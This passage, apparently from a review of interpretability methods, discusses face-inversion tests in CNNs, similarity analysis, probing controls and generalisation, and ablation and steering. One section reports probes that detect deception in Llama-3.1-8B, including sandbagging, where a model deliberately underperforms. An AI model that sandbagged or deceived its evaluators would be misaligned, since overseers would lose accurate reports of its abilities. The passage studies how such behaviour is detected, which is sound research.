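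*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers took five object-trained networks, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer to sort pictures into faces and objects. All five networks then labelled inverted faces as faces less often than upright ones, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. Inverting objects caused no comparable drop. Because the original training photographs might have contained some faces, eight assistants searched a different training set for pictures of people and removed those they found for a second experiment. The effect remained in four of the five networks.

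A difference in tasks helps reconcile the two results. Zhao and colleagues measured the inversion effect on face detection, which means telling faces from objects such as chairs. Yovel and colleagues measured it on identity, which is also what the effect in people concerns. A last layer that has learned from mostly upright faces may label an inverted one as an object simply because it looks unlike the training examples, which requires no specialised machinery for recognising individuals.

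Zhao and colleagues also tested identity recognition, by retraining the networks' last layer to name 1,000 people. The networks trained on the largest object dataset averaged 34% correct on new pictures, compared with 0.1% for guessing. All the pictures were upright, so the test would need to be repeated with inverted ones to settle whether identity recognition in such networks has an inversion effect.

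The 34% also shows that a network can encode a good deal about individual faces while it is still a novice at recognising them. The lower layers had never learned to tell people apart, but one new layer on top of them could often name the person.

### From errors to distances

Error rates reduce each comparison to a success or a failure. The distances between activations carry more detail, and researchers can measure them at every layer. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, did this with the Thatcher illusion, in which the eyes and mouth of a face are upside down relative to the rest. The altered face looks grotesque when upright and almost normal when inverted. Their index is

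$$T = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the activations for the normal and the altered face. If that distance is 6 when the faces are upright and 2 when they are inverted, the index is 4/8 = 0.5. Raw pixels always give 0, because rotating both pictures leaves the distance between them unchanged. A positive value therefore shows that the network's layers have introduced a difference between the orientations.

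*Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features* (Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, 2025) used distances between images to track how networks changed as they gained experience of faces. In raw pixels, a frontal picture and a half-turned picture of one person are further apart than frontal pictures of two different people. In a fully trained face network, the two pictures of the same person are closer together. Networks shifted from the first pattern to the second as their training sets grew. They also became more accurate at matching faces and more sensitive to the features that people rely on to identify a face. The researchers infer that all three changes depend on similar features. This is plausible but not certain, because separate abilities can improve together as a network gets more training.

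### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two separately trained networks through distances, so their lack of common coordinates doesn't matter. Researchers show both networks the same pictures, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert \phi(I_i) - \phi(I_j)\rVert, \qquad S(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}\left(D^A, D^B\right)$$

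Here $\phi(I_i)$ is the activation for picture $i$. A score of 1 means the distances in the two networks rise and fall together perfectly.

Three example pictures show a pine in the snow, an oak on grass and a dog in the snow. Experts A and B can both tell the species apart. The background network has learned only to tell snow from grass, and the novice only to tell trees from dogs.

| Network | Pine | Oak | Dog | Pine–oak distance | Pine–dog distance | Oak–dog distance |
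|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | (0, 5) | (0, −5) | (12, 0) | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Expert B | (5, 0) | (−5, 0) | (0, 12) | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Background network | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Novice | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The two experts have different activations for every picture, but the distances between pictures' activations are the same in both, so their similarity is 1. This is the intended result, because the experts differ only in the order of their coordinates. The background network's similarity to either expert is −0.5, which correctly marks it as different.

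The novice also has a similarity of exactly 1 with either expert, although it produces the same activation for the pine and the oak and so encodes nothing about species. This happens because the correlation depends only on the pattern of the distances, and in both the experts and the novice, the two trees are equally far from the dog and closer to each other. Using only three pictures exaggerates the problem. With many pines and oaks, the experts' distances would be larger between species than within them, unlike the novice's. But if the difference between trees and dogs is large enough, it still determines most of the correlation.

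### Why simple features dominate

In controlled experiments, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found this kind of imbalance in trained networks (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*). They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to produce two outputs. The easy output was a copy of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The network learned to give both outputs perfectly on new lists.

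The researchers then asked how much of the variation in the penultimate layer each feature accounted for. With the average activation subtracted, the measure is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W f(I_i) - \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}$$

where $f(I_i)$ is the feature's value for input $i$ and $W$ gives the best linear prediction of the activation from that value. A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, puts the easy feature at over 50% and the hard one at around 5%. Variance depends on squared distance, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the gap between the two values of the easy feature is about three times as wide.

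This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the variance. When the team trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads them over more dimensions. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

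Similarity analysis is most likely to miss features that are subtle, rare in the training data and late to develop. This makes it harder to compare experts with novices, because the features that separate a pine from an oak are likely to be subtler, rarer and later to develop than those that separate a tree from a dog.

This severely distorted comparisons between networks. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to a network computing only simple copies. In the follow-up, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. By the same logic, an expert that recognises trees and their species could look almost identical to a novice that recognises only trees, and two experts could look different because they compute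 species in different ways.

Which feature dominates can depend on the network's architecture, so researchers can't correct for this by assuming that the simplest feature is always too prominent. Lampinen and colleagues also trained vision networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour dominated in plain convolutional networks, as expected, but shape dominated in ResNets (whose layers add their outputs to a running total), even though ResNets learned colour faster.

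Changing the distance measure doesn't solve the problem either. Cosine distance gave similar results to ordinary distance. Giving every dimension equal weight would amplify noise, because at most two dimensions in the small network can affect its two outputs. Using only pictures of trees would help by removing the difference between trees and dogs, but that requires knowing in advance which distinction to look for. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible. If a network names species correctly but the analysis shows no species structure, the analysis has missed something.

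### What behaviour leaves undecided

Similar behaviour doesn't establish similar representations, even when researchers compare the behaviour in detail. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. They compared these judgements with the predictions of six VGG-16 networks trained on very different tasks, such as identifying people, reconstructing pictures or classifying objects. No network predicted the judgements significantly better than any other for randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front.

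The team then selected pairs on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, two of the networks trained on computer-generated faces, one to identify them and one to reconstruct them, matched human judgements less closely than the other four. The object network was among those four, so a network with no training in face identification did better than one that specialised in it. On more realistic faces the ranking changed again, and a network trained to identify real people did best, even on random pairs. An expert and a novice that score equally on one test may therefore score differently on another, if the researcher can find inputs for which their representations predict different answers.

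Differences in behaviour also have several possible explanations. A face network whose accuracy drops on inverted faces may not encode whose faces they are, or it may encode identity in a form that the matching test doesn't detect. *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a third hypothesis, that the network processes inverted faces as objects.

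A matching test can entirely miss information that a network's activations contain. Suppose the first number in an activation depends on lighting and the second on identity. Anna in bright light gives (10, 1), Anna in dim light gives (−10, 1), and Beth in bright light gives (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two pictures of Anna is −0.98, while the similarity between Anna and Beth in bright light is 0.98. This network would fail the test, even though the second number identifies the person in every picture.

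The object networks named 34% of faces correctly after only their last layer was retrained, which suggests that something like this happens in practice. The new layer could learn which differences mattered for identity, whereas cosine similarity weights every difference by its size. A probe has the same advantage because it also learns from labelled examples which parts of an activation to use.

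## Probes: what can be read from activations

To train a probe, a researcher starts with labelled inputs, such as thousands of chess boards marked "queen attacked" or "queen safe". The network processes each board with its weights frozen, and the researcher saves the activation at one layer. The probe then learns to predict the label from the activation. The researcher tests it on boards it did not train on, and repeats the procedure at other layers to find where the label is easiest to read.

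A high probe score shows that the probe can recover the label from the activations. But a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned, and most of the work in a good probing study is ruling those out.

### Training and testing

A logistic probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

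$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y=1$ means "attacked", $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the probe gives higher probabilities to the correct labels. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

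A difference-of-means probe involves no such search. Its direction is simply the difference between the two labels' averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$:

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the examples.

The two can disagree. For example, suppose a network produces two numbers for each board. The first depends on whether the queen is attacked, and the second on how crowded the board is.

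| Queen | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | (1, 6) | 10.5 | 5 |
| Attacked | (1, −2) | −5.5 | 5 |
| Safe | (0, 4) | 5.5 | −5 |
| Safe | (0, −4) | −10.5 | −5 |

The attacked boards average (1, 2) and the safe ones (0, 0), so $\theta$ is (1, 2). This probe labels a board "attacked" when its score is positive, and it gets two of the four boards wrong. The attacked boards happen to be more crowded, so $\theta$ mostly measures crowding. A logistic probe can learn to ignore the second number. With weights of (10, 0) and a constant of −5, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.993 on every board. It also correctly labels a new attacked board at (1, 0), which the first probe scores at −1.5 and mislabels as safe.

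The difference of means has almost nothing to tune. Li and Kim (2026) chose it for this reason in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They wanted to know how much a very simple probe could recover, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

A probe's score on new examples can be misleading if those examples closely resemble its training data. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed language models for features of a character's conduct, such as whether the character acted intentionally. One set of stories came from 11 templates of eight types, so a probe might do well on a new story by recognising a familiar template. The researchers therefore trained on seven types and tested on the eighth, repeating this for each type. They also trained separate probes for the Chinese and English versions, so that no probe was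 tested on a translation of a story it had seen in training.

The layer to probe should also be chosen on data separate from the final test, because the highest test score across layers would partly reflect luck. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of six models for whether a sentence was grammatical, then chose a layer for each model using sentences set aside from the training data. The middle layers generally did best, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

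### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough weights and examples can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They compared this with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

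| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

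Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. A comparison of expert and novice conditions could go wrong in the same way if one condition merely made the inputs easier to memorise.

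*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure the probe's capacity alone. It reports that control-task accuracy fell substantially under all three probing methods tested when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. If only the probe's capacity mattered, changing the model should have made no difference. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and a low value may mean that the activations encode word identity very clearly.

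When inputs don't repeat as words do, researchers usually shuffle the real labels among the training examples and train a second probe on them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this on three small tasks, including one with nested brackets. The real probes reached 100% on the brackets, while the shuffled ones averaged about 24%, which is what someone could score by knowing only the position in the sequence. For labels that are numbers, such as a player's rating, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the proportional reduction in error:

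$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}$$

If a probe's predictions of Elo were off by 100 points on average, and by 400 after shuffling, the reduction would be 0.75.

### When the input already contains the answer

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell from the board whether the queen is attacked. A network's activations are computed from the board, so it is not surprising that they contain this information too.

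Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this observation into a proof. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the network's activations for it, and $T$ a grammatical label. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so

$$I(T;R) \leq I(T;S)$$

If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption, then the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text it reads. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call the same problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from signals in the eye, even though the eye itself does not recognise them.

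This is a problem for the first hypothesis about novices, that the content is not encoded. If every board still produces its own activation at a low rating, the attack on the queen can in principle always be recovered from that activation. "Not encoded" can only mean that probes of some stated kind, with some stated amount of training, fail to recover it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists several rules that clash with intuitions about machine learning, including the rule that processing never adds information. A network's layers can still make information easier to use.

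Probing studies therefore need to show that the activations make a label easier to read than it was before. One control is to train a classifier on the input alone, as Lee did with the words and letters of the impossible statements. Pimentel and colleagues define the gain over such a control, $c(R)$, as

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

The control kept each word's identity and discarded its context. For parts of speech, BERT was estimated to have more information than the control in only five of 11 languages, because most words can be only one part of speech. For grammatical relations between words, it was estimated to have more in all 11 languages, but at most 12% more. A probe can therefore reach 97% accuracy when its control does almost as well.

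Another control uses a network with the same design but random weights. Such a network scrambles its input but usually keeps most of the information. If probes do as well on it as on the trained network, training has not made the label easier to read. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work in which limiting the probe's training examples helped to separate trained networks from random ones. With a large training set, a probe can learn the task from scrambled input.

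### When the label goes with format or topic

Suppose all the boards with attacked queens come from fast games and all the others from slow ones. A probe could then succeed by detecting the speed of the game. Shuffling the labels would not expose the problem, because it also breaks the link between the label and the speed of the game.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation of some evidence) respectively. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single dataset, with its own topics, wording and number of answer options, so a probe that recognised only the dataset would also score 100%.

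The team then removed from the activations everything that the dataset's name, the number of options and the length of the response could predict linearly. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the whole separation.

That goes further than the result allows. Suppose one number in the activation averages 5 for deduction, 3 for induction and 1 for abduction. The dataset's name predicts these averages perfectly because it identifies the type of reasoning. Subtracting the predictions leaves all three types with an average of 0, even if the original differences came entirely from reasoning. The method therefore guaranteed the fall to chance, and the paper's limitations section acknowledges that the subtraction may remove genuine signal. The authors add that the model's written reasoning matched the intended type only 42.5% of the time,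 but they judged this by similarity to handwritten descriptions. The experiment shows that 100% accuracy on these datasets is no evidence for separate modes of reasoning, but it can't rule them out.

If the label and the nuisance are only partly linked, researchers can shuffle labels only among examples with the same nuisance value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to identify which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUC in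 one model and 0.263 in another. A chess researcher could likewise shuffle attack labels only among boards with the same number of pieces.

Matched sentence pairs remove other differences that a probe could detect instead of grammar. Li and Kim used pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", which differ only in the word that breaks the rule. They also probed the token just before that word, where a successful probe would be detecting something other than grammar because the error has not yet appeared. At that token, the probes scored within 3 percentage points of probes trained on shuffled labels. Once the error appeared, they scored well above them.

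The hardest test for a probe is a new dataset with different topics and quirks. Two studies from 2026 used this test and got very different results.

### Proficiency probes that failed on new corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, asked whether language models represent how well a writer knows a foreign language. They collected 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages: Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese. Each essay had a level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged.

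The researchers ran the essays, each preceded by an instruction to assess its level, through seven embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The models had 0.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. At every fifth layer, the researchers trained five types of probe, three linear and two with a hidden layer. Some probes treated the levels as a scale and others as separate categories. The baseline was a classifier that used only the essay's length, average sentence length and average word length.

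The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays at true level $i$ that the probe places at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the same predictions were randomly assigned to the essays. Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance-level agreement scores 0.

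In the first test, the researchers mixed all nine corpora and held back a fifth of the essays. In the second, they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth.

| Average kappa | Mixed corpora | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Length baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On a new corpus, thousands of activations predicted a writer's level barely better than three measures of length. Neither larger models nor more flexible probes solved this problem. The best probe on the mixed corpora, a classifier with a hidden layer on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fell from 0.740 there to 0.473 on new corpora. The highest score on new corpora was 0.520, from plain linear regression on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The middle layers were consistently best on mixed corpora, but the best layer varied erratically on new ones.

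The make-up of the corpora may explain this. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were at level A2 or B1, while 373 of the 488 essays in one of the English corpora were at B2 or above. A probe that only recognised the language could therefore predict the level fairly well. The labels also differed in origin, as one corpus used the level of the course a student attended and another derived its levels from 37 judges' comparisons of pairs of essays.

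Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing is not a reliable way to find a measure of proficiency that holds across languages. The evidence supports this for probes trained on such corpora. It is weaker evidence that the models encode no such measure, partly because kappa penalizes a probe for assigning the wrong levels even when it ranks the essays correctly. If half the essays in a new corpus were at A2 and half at B1, a probe that placed every essay exactly one level too high would rank them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but its kappa would be only 0.33. The fall in the scores may therefore reflect both a failure to tell good writers from weak ones and a failure to match each corpus's standards.

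The result is still a reason for caution in studies of how models represent a user's expertise. The probe for users' education in LLaMa2Chat-13B scored 96% on conversations that language models had written in the same way as its training conversations, so that score is comparable to the first column of the table, not the second.

### Grammaticality probes that carried over

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained logistic probes to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on three English benchmarks of grammatical judgement, which contain much subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself".

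They compared each probe with the probability that the language model assigned to a sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was about 0.76 on the largest benchmark, against 0.60 for probability, and about 0.81 against 0.69 on another. However, the probes did worse than probability at distinguishing plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from implausible ones ("The actor won the battle"). Both sentences are grammatical, so a probe for grammar should do badly on this test. Doing well would have suggested that the probes were detecting oddness in general, as Lee's probe for impossibility may have done.

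Probes trained only on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, their AUC ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for probability. In the smallest model, the probes were close to chance in several languages. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones.

Li and Kim ran a stricter version of the test on 25 models. They trained a probe on one kind of grammatical error and tested it on others, giving 1,600 combinations of training and test set per model. A probe counted as successful if it did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. With activations from the end of the sentence, the success rate was 94% in Llama-3.1-8B but only 8% in Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million parameters. Excluding combinations where both sets involved the same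 kind of error lowered the rate by only about 2 points on average.

Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so the researchers reversed the link by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Still, successful grammar probes on English averaged only about 67% accuracy in the five strongest models, where guessing scores 50%.

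The training data probably explains much of the contrast with proficiency. Each damaged sentence was paired with an intact one on the same topic and in the same style, so topic and style could not predict the label. Li and Kim's benchmarks were paired in the same way, but learner essays have no counterparts that differ only in the writer's level. Proficiency also combines skills that examiners weigh differently, whereas "The cats licked itself" is wrong by anyone's standard. And the grammar studies mostly scored rankings, or compared accuracy with chance on balanced sets, so a new benchmark with a different standard could not lower their scores as much as a new corpus lowers kappa.

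### Simple and flexible probes

A linear probe cannot read some of the information in activations. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the queen is attacked, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is safe. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. A probe with a hidden layer can learn that the two numbers have the same sign when the queen is attacked.

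How flexible should a probe be, then? Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe available, however complex. A probe $q$ can only put a lower limit on the information in the activations,

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. A better probe raises the limit. On this view there is no difference between extracting the label and learning the task. Hewitt and Liang want the opposite, a probe too weak to learn the task by itself. Barez and colleagues also recommend simple probes, and warn that a complex enough mapping can find a chosen structure even in a randomly initialised network.

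Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe depends on the purpose. Researchers who only want to predict the label should use the strongest probe, while those who want to know whether the next layer could easily use the information should use a probe that resembles that layer. Linear probes are the usual choice, but they only approximate the next layer, since most layers of a language model are not linear.

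Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced the choice with a measurement of effort. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, using as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of labels without help, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then make the next block cheaper to send, and they retrain after every block. With $K$ possible labels and $t_1$ examples in the first block, the total cost is

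$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{activations})$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose half of 1,000 invented boards have attacked queens. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. In the expert condition, a probe trained on those 100 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on all the rest, which takes another 137 bits, for a total of 237. In the novice condition, the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6 on the next 400 boards and reaches 0.9 after training on 500, for a total of 471 bits. The two final probes are equally good, so ordinary accuracy would show no difference, but extracting the attack takes about twice as many bits in the novice condition.

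### Comparing an expert with a novice

Comparing probes across conditions requires the same inputs in both. If the low-rated games contain simpler positions, a difference in probe accuracy may come from the positions. When Maia-2 runs the same boards at both ratings, each board should be in the training set for both conditions or the test set for both, for the same reason that Yu and colleagues kept translations apart. Otherwise the probe's accuracy may come partly from test boards that it was trained on at the other rating.

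The researcher trains one probe in each condition and tests both probes in both conditions. For separately trained networks, only the within-network tests make sense. In the earlier toy example of a recoded attack, the expert probe, (2, 1, 2), could not separate the novice's attacked boards from the safe ones. The reverse test also fails, because the novice probe, (1, 2, −2), gives 3 for both the expert's attacked boards, (3, 3, 3), and the safe ones, (1, 2, 1). Recoding predicts that each probe will succeed in its own condition and fail in the other.

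But a probe can also fail to transfer for a trivial reason. In another toy example, a low rating adds (0, 5, 0) to every activation. The expert probe scores attacked boards at 15 and safe ones at 6, with its threshold halfway between, at 10.5. In the novice condition the scores become 20 and 11, so the probe labels every board "attacked" and its accuracy drops to 50%, even though every attacked board still scores higher than every safe one. Reporting AUC along with accuracy reveals this, and so does subtracting each condition's average before testing.

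Scores near the ceiling can hide a real difference. If probes detect attacked queens with 99% accuracy in both conditions, the novice's encoding may still be much less clear. The researcher can probe for something harder, such as a threat two moves away, train the probes on fewer examples, or compare description lengths. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) had this problem with one of their three test sets, where the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874. They treated that set as uninformative about which refinements helped.

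### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Yoo and Skapars trained a probe to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B's role-played answers and tested it in other situations. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the probe's AUC was only 0.606. A second probe, trained on sandbagging examples, reached 0.869 using only 100 directions taken from the role-play activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model encodes deception differently when sandbagging, or fails to encode it.

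The researchers then trained a probe on the role-play examples using only a small subset of those directions, about 14 on average. It scored 0.832 on sandbagging. They had chosen the subset using labelled sandbagging examples, so the score is a limit on what is possible, and the procedure is not a method for new situations. But the result shows that the original training data contained a direction that worked in both settings. The ordinary probe had learned to rely on other directions that happened to work for role-play.

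A probe can also fail because the researcher applied it to the wrong layer. Li and Kim examined only the final layer of each model, although Wang and colleagues had generally found grammar easiest to read in the middle layers. Li and Kim acknowledge that the grammatical contrasts they failed to detect may exist in a form their probe misses. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that the information is absent.

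A probe's failure is stronger evidence that the information is absent when the same type of probe, with the same boards and the same number of examples, succeeds in the expert condition. The evidence is stronger still if probes fail at every layer, with or without hidden units. In *Refit the Probe*, for example, a linear probe scored only 0.560 and one with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the poor result was not just a limit of linear probes. Even then, the network's own later layers might recover information that every probe missed, and testing that requires changing the network.

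## Interventions: whether the network uses what can be read

In the toy chess network, boards with an attacked queen average (3, 3, 3) and boards with a safe queen average (1, 2, 1), so a probe can easily tell them apart. But if the next layer subtracts the third number from the first and ignores the second, it gets 0 from both kinds of board, and the attack doesn't affect its output.

The gap between the two averages, (2, 1, 2), lies in the layer's null space, the set of changes to its input that leave its result the same. The residual stream still carries the information onward, and a later layer may use it. But Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

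A network can also use information that a linear probe can't read. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and gave it a nonlinear output stage. The network got about 95% of the test problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%.

Researchers can find out what a network uses by removing a direction, adding one, copying in activations from another run, or turning individual features up and down.

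### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting what a probe has found and measuring the damage. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Removing the direction (2, 1, 2) turns both the average attacked board (3, 3, 3) and the average safe board (1, 2, 1) into (−1/3, 4/3, −1/3), so no later layer can distinguish the two averages.

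Removing one direction is rarely enough in a real network, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. The team therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They did this to BERT's final activations, just before it predicts a word. Before the removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

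| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

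The control in the last column is essential because deleting 585 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations greatly lowers accuracy, whatever those directions encode. Only the further drop from 56.5% to 12.3% is evidence that BERT uses detailed parts of speech.

To check whether they had deleted anything else, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered to 93% for detailed parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations between words, so removing the grammatical relations had probably removed unrelated information too.

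Phrase endings were easy to read, but removing them did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would lower word-prediction accuracy. BERT may still use phrase endings. The researchers removed them after the last layer, and they suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them. BERT could also see the word it was supposed to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7% and fell to 56.2% after they removed phrase endings, compared with 57.3% after they removed random directions. Removing phrase endings may therefore have a small effect when the word is hidden.

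If removing information leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have been using that information. Barez and colleagues warn that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, may preserve the behaviour. The removal may also have been incomplete. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes checking whether the removal was complete with separate probes trained only on unaltered activations. After a complete removal, these probes should assign equal probability to every value of the property.

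More powerful methods can remove information that linear probes miss, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that they may also do more collateral damage. Testing the network on an unrelated task helps detect such damage. If deleting "queen attacked" also makes a chess network play illegal moves, a blunder is only weak evidence that the network was using the deleted information.

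### Steering with a user's expertise

Removal tests whether a network needs a direction. Steering tests whether adding more of it changes the output. The user-expertise direction that Fuentes and Mueller built is a good example, because they tested it on two tasks and in three models. In symbols, their direction and the steered activation are

$$e = \bar h_{\text{expert}} - \bar h_{\text{novice}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

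Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. A prompt's expertise score is $h \cdot e / \lVert e \rVert$, measured at its last token.

They measured the reading level of answers to work questions by averaging two standard readability formulas. Both formulas use the number of words per sentence. One also uses syllables per word, and the other uses the share of words that most ten-year-olds wouldn't know. Steering changed the reading level in the expected direction, by amounts that varied with the profession. The formulas don't distinguish deeper answers from wordier ones.

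In the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller also tried a second direction, built from résumés that fit the advertised job and résumés that did not. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model hired.

| Model | Direction | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | User expertise | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fitting résumé | 39.4 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
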